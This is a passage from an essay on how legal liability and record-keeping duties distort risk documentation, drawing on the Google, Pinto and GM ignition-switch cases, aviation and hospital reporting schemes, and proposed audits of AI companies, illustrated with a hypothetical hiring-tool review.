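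The memorandum quotes an employee who asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread". It also describes an email that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent to a colleague who was not a lawyer about a press story. Pichai labelled the email privileged and asked the company's general counsel for advice, but the general counsel apparently never replied.

These were allegations by Google's opponent. The department counted 9,329 documents in which a generic request for advice appeared close to the name of one of five lawyers, but that search would also have found genuine requests. By the department's account, Google's outside lawyers also dropped the claim of privilege for tens of thousands of documents after the government challenged it, which is stronger evidence.

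The judge, Amit Mehta, called the email policy "eyebrow raising" but probably not sanctionable, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. He later wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail", as *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports. He still imposed no sanctions in August 2024, though this did not mean he found that the company had behaved properly. Above the Law's *Maybe Dont Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject to Lit Hold* (2024) explains that he did not think he needed the evidence to establish that Google had broken the law.

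Judges in two other competition cases were harsher. James Donato ruled that Google had left employees to decide whether to preserve their chats after litigation began, although its system typically deleted chats after 24 hours. Courthouse News reports that Google then had to produce about 52,000 more chats. Donato also called the company's use of privilege labels a "frankly astonishing abuse". Leonie Brinkema, who heard the case about online advertising, told Google before trial that its policies on preserving evidence were "absolutely inappropriate and improper", according to Legal Dive. She later wrote that its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable". *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* describes Google training that recommended "off the record" chats over email for sensitive topics.

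The rulings establish that Google's practices kept evidence from its opponents, but they concern competition and do not show that engineers recorded fewer safety risks. Deletion would harm a risk file more than false privilege labels would, because a mislabeled email stays inside the company, where the next reviewer may still find it, while a deleted chat is lost to colleagues as well as to courts.

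### The Pinto trial and the Pinto story

Viscusi traces part of the car industry's reluctance to analyse risks to *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* The popular account of the case is wrong in ways that matter to anyone deciding what to write down. In that account, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would cost less than an $11 repair to each Pinto, and a jury that saw the calculation punished the company with $125 million in damages.

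In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement.

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes the evidence against Ford. In the company's crash tests, the fuel tank had ruptured at 21 miles per hour. Engineers had sent the results to the managers who approved production. Several small changes, costing $15.30 per car in total, would have protected the tank in a crash at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and left out the changes to save money. Other evidence supported him. For example, at a meeting in April 1971, managers had discussed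 a report on the savings from delaying such changes. The court's account is not neutral, because it resolved conflicts in the evidence in favour of the side that had won at trial, as appeal courts do.

Ford made its famous calculation in another document, comparing $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits and counting each burn death as $200,000. Viscusi notes that Ford prepared it because the company expected a new federal safety rule, and that it covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. He says the plaintiffs' side used it in court anyway. But the appeal court's statement of the facts relies on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and other Ford reports, so the verdict is poor evidence that juries punish companies simply for weighing costs against lives.

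Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company is evidence that proof a company knew about a risk is expensive for the company. Gray's family won its compensation under strict liability, which did not depend on what Ford knew. The punitive damages did depend on it, and they made up 98 per cent of the jury's award. The trial judge then cut them from $125 million to $3.5 million, which was still just over half of the reduced total.

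The popular story also exaggerates how deadly the Pinto was compared with other cars. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on research by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos a year, compared with 7.3 for all small cars. But the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire was about a fifth higher than that of similar cars (2.74 against 2.24), so the written warnings were about a real weakness.

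### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a car fire. GM had compared the cost of moving the fuel tank, $8.59 per car, with about $2.40 in expected benefits. But real verdicts can't show whether jurors objected to the written comparison or to the decision that followed it.

Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), tried to separate the two by giving 489 jury-eligible people different versions of a hypothetical case. A car company had chosen not to spend $40 million redesigning an electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths at $4 million per life. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. In a follow-up study, 206 people read further versions.

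| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company did not use (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

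US road safety regulators used the $3 million figure at the time. By their method, the company was entitled to reject a change that cost $4 million per life, yet the median award was ten times as high as when the company had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company more careful. MacCoun, replying in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy.

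The versions differed in what the companies believed as well as in what they documented. The company that did no analysis thought any risk would be insignificant, while the others had put a value on the lives they expected to lose. Participants may therefore have been punishing companies for knowingly accepting deaths, which many people consider worse than misjudging a risk. They also answered a survey without hearing witnesses or debating with other jurors. Real awards often shrink afterwards, as Ford's did, and GM's fell to about $1 billion.

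Doing no analysis gave a company little protection, since 85 per cent of participants still wanted to punish it. When a company explained why it did such analyses and what they had achieved, the median award against it was no higher than against the company that had done none. A hiring reviewer who records the age gap and her reasons for accepting it may therefore expose her company to less legal risk than one who records only the numbers, although nobody has run this experiment with an AI product.

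A company that avoids analysis can also miss a good reason to act. GM had valued each life at $200,000. Viscusi repeats its fuel tank calculation with $7 million per life, a typical estimate from economic research at the time of the trial, and gets a benefit of $77 per car against a cost of $8.59. A better analysis would have shown GM that moving the tank was worth the cost. He wants the law to keep sound analyses from being used against the companies that write them.

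### When a written warning forces a company to act

Casper and colleagues see the same legal risk as a reason for hope, because a company that knows a court may read its records has a strong motive to deal with any danger described in them. *The 6D effect*, an earlier version of the argument, therefore advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing.

The post's examples support only part of this. It cites the Pinto and the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, where, according to the post, the company managing the building had ignored numerous fire safety warnings. In both cases, the warnings helped the victims' lawyers afterward but had not led anyone to prevent the harm. When a warning works, the case seldom reaches court, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how often warnings work. Karnofsky describes Anthropic staff hesitating to weaken filters because they would have to explain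 it publicly, which is closer to the evidence the argument needs.

Casper and colleagues accept that companies will suppress records if allowed to, and that voluntary reports can be selective. They want governments to make records compulsory and expose them to outside scrutiny. Developers would have to assess risks, commission independent assessments and report incidents. The authorities would receive full versions of these documents, and the public would receive redacted ones. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions the researchers reviewed in February 2025, including the EU and the United States, had given courts that power.

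A warning can force a company to act and also give it a reason to prevent the warning. In an invented example, a fault has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit and costs 5 to fix, and the company considers only its own costs.

| What the file contains | Loss in a lawsuit | Expected loss without the fix | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no duty to record | 20 | 2 | Leave the fault |
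| A clear warning | 100 | 10 | Fix it |
| Nothing, despite a duty that courts enforce | 100 | 10 | Fix it |
| A bland entry that satisfies the duty | 30 | 3 | Leave the fault |

Once someone has written a clear warning, the company saves money by fixing the fault. But it would rather nobody wrote one, because silence costs it only 2. A duty to record removes the advantage of silence if courts treat a missing warning as severely as an ignored one. They can only do this if they learn that someone noticed the fault, for example from a colleague or test results. If the reviewer spotted the age gap and told no one, her file looks the same as if she had never noticed it.

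The company does better with the bland entry as long as its loss in court is below 50. How courts would treat such an entry probably depends on how much they can learn from other documents.

### How GM met a reporting duty with the word "convenience"

US law required car makers to tell the road safety regulator about a safety-related defect within five days of identifying it. This duty started only when the company decided that a defect was related to safety. GM officials classed a faulty ignition switch as a matter of "convenience". According to Viscusi, the company estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost about $100 million, and did not report the defect until February 2014.

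GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims. The regulator fined the company $35 million, the legal maximum. Viscusi found no sign that GM had estimated how many lives a recall would save. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million, enough to justify the recall. He acknowledges that this calculation relies on hindsight.

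Viscusi suspects that earlier verdicts led GM to avoid both risk analyses and frank language, but he says the causal link is not known. GM's habits in meetings also contributed. Managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing that somebody should act while intending to do nothing. Franker reports might not have changed this habit, but they would have made it harder to describe the switch problem as a matter of convenience.

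The case is the closest available evidence on a duty that staff can meet or escape through their choice of words. It suggests that making such a duty compulsory is not enough when the company decides which label applies. The AI Act leaves similar room, because a provider must document foreseeable unintended outcomes but the hiring reviewer could describe the age gap as "minor variation between applicant groups". An inspector who sees only that phrase has little reason to ask about older applicants. If the test results by age are also provided, the inspector or a rejected applicant's lawyer can compare them with her description.

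## Which ways of recording and reviewing decisions distort them least?

An inspector who has the test results broken down by age can check whether "minor variation" was a fair description. This exposes misleading wording, but it does less to correct a judgment the reviewer had already skewed to please her manager or protect herself. Reformers have therefore proposed changing when assessors write, which decisions auditors check and what happens to people who report a problem. Aviation and medicine have decades of experience with some of these ideas, but there is hardly any evidence on how they affect AI risk assessors.

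### Writing the estimate before the decision

A reviewer who writes her file after the launch decision already has a position to defend. If she dates and locks her risk estimate before the decision, she can't quietly adjust it to match. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside auditors of the most advanced AI companies pre-register their work by stating their questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results. Scientists do this so that they can't choose a flattering criterion afterwards.

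Before testing the hiring tool, the reviewer would write down the largest acceptable gap between age groups. After testing, but before the launch meeting, she would record the probability that the true gap exceeds that limit, her reasons, and what evidence would change her mind.

The best evidence for writing first is the 1989 experiment on political opinions, but even people who wrote first shifted their opinions towards those of listeners whose views they knew. The reviewer would therefore need to write her estimate before she learns what the product manager wants, which is hard in a company that is keen to launch.

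A numerical estimate also lets the company score her. Suppose she believes the chance of an unacceptable gap is 20 per cent. Her expected Brier score, as used in the forecasting tournament, is 0.32 if she writes 20 per cent, 0.365 if she writes a reassuring 5 per cent, and 0.5 if she writes a cautious 50 per cent. Lower scores are better, so shading her estimate in either direction worsens her expected score. She makes too few launch decisions for a reliable score, but she could also forecast outcomes she will soon learn, such as whether a second test will confirm the gap.

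The main drawback is legal risk. If the company launches anyway, her 20 per cent figure is the kind of clear written warning a plaintiff's lawyer looks for. A locked plan can also fail to cover a problem nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to remain free to widen an inquiry as they learn more. A dated note explaining the change would allow this without erasing the original plan.

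### Checking decisions at random

Companies tend to investigate decisions after something has gone wrong, so an assessor learns that an approval can get her into trouble but a refusal almost never will. Reviewing a random sample of decisions would also hold her accountable for refusing things that were safe.

The next table describes an invented company that makes 200 decisions a year.

| Type of decision | Number in a year | Checked if only incidents lead to a review | Expected in a random sample of 20 |
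|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that caused harm | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Approval that caused no harm | 147 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Unnecessary refusal | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Justified refusal | 30 | 0 | 3 |

The random sample finds unnecessary refusals that nobody would otherwise have examined, but it will usually miss all three harmful approvals, so the company also needs to keep investigating incidents. It could also sample refusals more heavily than approvals, since there are fewer refusals.

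*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random checks it takes to find a recurring fault. If a fraction f of the work has the fault, the chance that n checks find at least one case is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work is faulty, auditors need 9 checks for at least a 90 per cent chance of finding a case and 17 for at least 99 per cent. When 5 per cent is faulty, they need 45 checks and 90 checks respectively. The calculation assumes that faults occur independently, which may not be true if one bad template causes many of them.

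Auditors can't observe what a blocked tool would have done, but they can test it further or ask a second assessor to judge the same evidence without knowing the first verdict. They should also keep reviewers from seeing what happened after each approval, to prevent outcome bias.

With random checks, auditors would spend most of their time on sound decisions. Small companies would also learn little, because even if auditors checked all four decisions a reviewer made in a year, they would have only a 19 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 5 per cent of her work. The argument for random checks rests on outcome bias and this arithmetic, and Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried their sampling scheme at a real company.

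### Separating the estimate from its consequences

An assessor could estimate the probability of harm, while an executive weighs what society would lose from a restriction against what it would lose from a harmful release, and signs the decision. The assessor would be accountable for the accuracy of her estimate, and the executive for accepting the risk. This division is meant to reduce both defensive caution and the pressure to be lenient that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. Anthropic's new policy also loosened the link between assessing risk and deciding what to do, by making less depend on a risk report's conclusions.

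The evidence comes mostly from organisations that failed to keep the roles apart. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing certify more and more of its own work, until the company was certifying 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In internal surveys, 39 per cent reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts to keep to Boeing's timetable. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

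Those surveys do not establish that pressure on staff caused the crashes. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, emphasise that Boeing changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review and that pilots lacked training to handle its errors. An independent assessor might have caught both problems, but only by examining how the software, aircraft and pilots worked together.

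Financial auditing shows the limits of separating auditors from the companies they audit. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A 2002 law reduced some of these conflicts of interest, but according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors still depend on their clients, and inspectors have repeatedly found audits too procedural and inattentive to detail.

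Using an assessor from outside the product team also has drawbacks. The assessor knows less about the product, and Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without their own expertise can become "rubber stamps". Separating the assessor from the executive who makes the decision lets each blame the other, since the assessor can say she only provided a number and the executive can say he relied on it.

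### Confidential reports in aviation

In 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a review of aviation reporting, recounts that a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody informed the other airlines.

The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work on 15 April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence, and the FAA gives those who report limited immunity from penalties. The reports go to NASA, the US space agency, because the FAA expected people to report more if their accounts did not go straight to the regulator that could punish them.

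This protection is aimed at the fourth distortion, leaving a risk out of the record. It also gives pilots a self-interested reason to report, and even a report filed only for self-protection tells other pilots about the hazard. According to General Aviation News' *Increasing safety one report at a time* (2012), some pilots call a report a "Get Out of Jail Free" card and others call it a "Cover Your Butt" card.

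Reporting has risen from an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now puts the monthly figure above 10,000. Some of the growth must come from the increase in flying, so it does not measure how much more candid people have become.

Better evidence that confidentiality matters comes from cases where it was threatened. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen report that when people who had used a confidential system faced exposure, for example in court, reporting fell dramatically or even stopped. They add that confidential reports tend to be more candid than others.

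It is much harder to establish whether the reports made flying safer. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* notes that US accidents have declined over the past 20 years even though people fly more hours. Better aircraft and training alone could explain that decline.

The number of reports is a poor guide to safety, so a manager who rewarded either more reports or fewer could easily reward the wrong thing. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes a separate US Air Force scheme that received 688 reports in the 2024 financial year and was on course for about 543 in 2025. A charter-airline scheme recorded 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) says that fall could reflect the season, safer flying or less willingness to report.

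Denmark went further than the United States. Its law made reporting compulsory, protected people from prosecution based on their reports, and made it illegal for the authorities to disclose those reports, according to a paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. This combination answers the complaint that voluntary reports are selective, although a regulator still can't easily punish someone for failing to report an event that only that person noticed.

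### Protected reports in American hospitals

Hospitals have had less success. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals send accounts of mistakes to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that analyse them and suggest improvements. With few exceptions, opponents in a lawsuit can't obtain these accounts. The protection doesn't cover a patient's medical record or other original information, so a hospital can't make the underlying facts secret by reporting them.

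The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the programme's results after 20 years. Its report, *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), concludes that the programme helped some hospitals but fell short nationally. In 2008, when the organisations began operating, 27 per cent of hospital patients on Medicare suffered harm from their care, compared with 25 per cent in 2018.

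Hospitals seem to have become better at noticing harm. They missed 86 per cent of harmful events in one HHS OIG study and 49 per cent in a later one, according to the trade publication TechTarget. But recording more events reduces harm only if hospitals act on them, and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page adds that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded and improved their care after even fewer.

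None of this isolates the effect of legal protection, because the programme is voluntary and the national figures include hospitals that never joined. According to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), more than half of acute-care hospitals had joined, and nearly all of those found the programme valuable. Participants' opinions are weak evidence about harm, but they make it unlikely that the programme was useless.

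Many hospitals also did not trust the protection. Courts in different states interpreted the law differently, and some hospitals feared that the health department would punish them for what they disclosed. In 2022 the national database received 200,110 reports, although one patient safety organisation says it collects 500,000 a year. A promise of confidentiality can't change much of what people write if they doubt it will hold.

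Experts at one patient advocacy group told HHS OIG of the opposite concern: they suspected that some hospitals reported events mainly to keep information about them from patients and families. OIG did not establish whether this happens, but hospitals have a clear incentive to do it.

Compulsory reporting has not worked well either. The sample for HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* included 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported only five. Fifteen events is a tiny sample, but it doesn't support the idea that a duty to report is enough by itself.

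An AI reporting system would probably resemble aviation's more closely if one trusted body received the reports and could not punish anyone. Unlike in aviation, though, a reader might recognise the company, and perhaps the author, even without names, because only a few companies train the most advanced models.

### Safe harbours for following a guideline

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions, such as following a recognised guideline. It should reduce defensive decisions, because an assessor who has followed the guideline no longer needs to protect herself with extra tests or an unnecessary refusal.

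The objection is that this rewards a reviewer for following a guideline even when she should have known better. A guideline that removed most of the blame for a missed harm could make her too lax, as the complete file could in the earlier arithmetic. If the guideline didn't require testing by age, she could ignore the age gap and still avoid most of the blame.

In *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked US lawyers to analyse hypothetical cases involving medical AI tools. In one, a translation tool leaked patients' data. The lawyers would expect a doctor to investigate the tool less if her hospital required her to use it than if she chose it herself. That seems fair to a doctor who had no choice, but it also gives her less reason to question the tool. The researchers interviewed only eight lawyers, besides the two who helped design the study.

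It's uncertain how much a safe harbour would reduce defensive decisions. Waxman and colleagues found little change in emergency doctors' care after three US states made it much harder to sue them. The comparison is imperfect because those laws did not require doctors to follow a guideline, but the finding suggests that legal protection alone may not overcome habit or mistrust.

Brundage and colleagues warn against giving AI companies "something for nothing", such as a wide liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it even with the best available practices.

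They are more favourable to safe harbours for auditors and outside researchers, who may avoid examining the riskiest systems if a company can sue them or close their accounts. The protection would apply only to people who follow good practice and disclose their findings responsibly. It should also avoid a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm the audit was supposed to cover.

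A guideline could reduce the problem by protecting reviewers who give reasons for departing from it as well as those who follow it. If the reviewer added a test by age and explained why, she would be as safe as if she had followed the standard list. Somebody would still have to judge her reasons afterwards, so she would have less certainty than a simple checklist offers.

### Questioning people instead of reading their files

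Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, propose examining what people understand rather than what they have written. They are concerned that, with AI now writing most of the code at leading AI companies, staff may approve work they don't understand. In public AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36 per cent of their early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. This suggests that people are paying less attention, though it doesn't prove that they understand less.

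In a comprehension audit, outside experts choose pieces of work, some at random, and study them without telling the people responsible. For each piece, they then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The team spends up to 90 minutes explaining what the work does, how it can fail and why they made their choices. Team members can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them must show adequate understanding of each important aspect of the work.

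The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problems. Individuals face no discipline, and the result must not affect their performance reviews. The report goes to the team, its managers, the company's leaders and anyone responsible for overseeing them. They can appeal to a review board.

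Comprehension audits target paperwork that displaces real work. A reviewer gains little from a polished document if she can't explain it, and an AI system can't write her answers. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But no AI company has tried a comprehension audit yet, so the effects of the audit itself are unknown.

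A trial would take up the time of experts who could otherwise be testing the system. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. This doesn't count the auditors' initial training at the company.

They also discuss several objections. People might cram for the meeting, so they get little notice. Auditors might ask only superficial questions, so they need technical expertise and full access. Staff might become scapegoats for systems that nobody could fully understand. To prevent this, the auditors don't expect anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows, and the team is responsible as a group.

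Some problems would remain. Colleagues will know who could not answer, whatever the rules say about blame, and a failure would still delay a release. Missing documents count against the team, so staff would still have some reason to produce defensive paperwork. Auditors may also overrate people who explain themselves well, as readers did in the forecasting tournament.

The audit also measures understanding, not the quality or honesty of a decision. Under the proposed rules, an error of scientific judgment does not count as a failure of comprehension. A reviewer could give excellent answers and pass even if she privately thought the age gap was serious but approved the tool because her file was complete.

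### The case for strict records

People who want stricter records can reply that companies could use almost every reform here to avoid accountability. Confidential reports can keep evidence from victims, safe harbours can excuse poor judgment, and flexible methods let a company choose the auditor or test that suits it. A fixed list of required tests would at least stop a careless company from leaving out the test it expects to fail.

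Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking, while loose ones encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion. They cite Goodhart's law, that people who have to meet a target start to work towards the measurement instead of what it was supposed to measure. For example, a company that must reach a certain score for fairness between age groups could tune its product to the test data.

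Their example from food safety supports using several independent checks. Dairy farmers, processing plants and regulators can each test milk in different ways, so one test may catch contamination that another misses. In 2008 a Chinese producer nevertheless sold baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. A company's own certificate would have offered parents little protection. Confidence in Chinese milk had still not recovered a decade later.

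Strict records are less useful against deliberate deception, and making the forms longer doesn't fix this. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial audits have a poor record of detecting fraud, with well-known failures at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. They think auditors must either say openly that they can't rule out some kinds of deception, or get unusually deep access and test much harder.

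Strict rules also make sense only if the methods they require are good enough to keep using. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents about auditing AI systems as a whole, including how their parts work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one. If a regulator required today's methods in every detail, companies might have to repeat weak tests for years.

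The two sides disagree less if the facts and opinions in a file follow different rules. The law could require complete test results, broken down by age, and forbid companies to remove them, while giving the reviewer more freedom and protection when she interprets them. The Patient Safety Act already makes a similar distinction between medical records and the analysis of a mistake. Separate rules would only partly solve the problem, because someone still decides which tests to run, and a company could try to label an inconvenient fact as analysis.

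### A file for the hiring tool

Suppose the hiring company combines these methods for its new version. Before testing, the reviewer writes that the shortlisting rate for applicants over fifty may be at most 5 percentage points below the rate for younger applicants. The test then shortlists 30 of 90 older applicants (33 per cent) and 315 of 900 younger ones (35 per cent).

The measured gap is about 2 points, well within the limit. But the test included only 90 older applicants, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points in their favour to 12 points against them. Earlier versions showed no gap, so the reviewer puts the chance that the true gap exceeds 5 points at 20 per cent. She locks that estimate before she meets the product manager. She also notes that testing 900 older applicants would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to 4.

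An executive outside the product team compares the risk to applicants with the cost of waiting. He postpones the launch by two weeks to get the additional data and signs a page explaining why. Meanwhile, an engineer realises that a data filter had removed long CVs, many of them from older people, and reports the mistake in confidence to a hypothetical outside body. A new law would have to protect the report.

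| Part of the file | Who writes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan with the 5-point limit | Reviewer, before testing | Internal audit; regulators on request |
| Full results by age, including the number of applicants | Testing team | Internal audit; regulators on request |
| Estimate of 20 per cent, with reasons and doubts | Reviewer, before the launch meeting | The executive and internal audit; regulators on request |
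| Decision to wait, with the expected costs | Executive | The board and internal audit; regulators on request |
| Correction to the data filter | Testing team | Same readers as the test results |
| Confidential account of how the mistake happened | Engineer | Outside reporting body; other companies get the lesson without names |
| Summary of the tests, their limits and the decision | Company, with an auditor confirming that it is fair | The public |

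The last row follows Brundage and colleagues, who recommend giving the full audit report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, and a shorter version to everyone else. The correction has its own row because the fault must also be recorded outside the confidential account, or the next reviewer could use the same faulty data.

Six months after the launch, internal auditors might select this file at random. They would not know whether anyone had complained about the tool. They would ask the reviewer why she chose 5 points, how she arrived at 20 per cent and what would have made her recommend refusal. They would also ask whether two weeks of extra testing was worth the delay, because an unnecessary delay also counts as a false alarm.

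If a rejected applicant sued, the court could order the company to hand over everything except the engineer's confidential account. The applicant's lawyer would probably quote the reviewer's 20 per cent estimate. But the same file would show that the company had set a limit in advance and delayed its launch to find out whether the tool met it. If the executive had ignored the estimate and launched at once, the reviewer's honest number would have given the lawyer much stronger evidence against the company.
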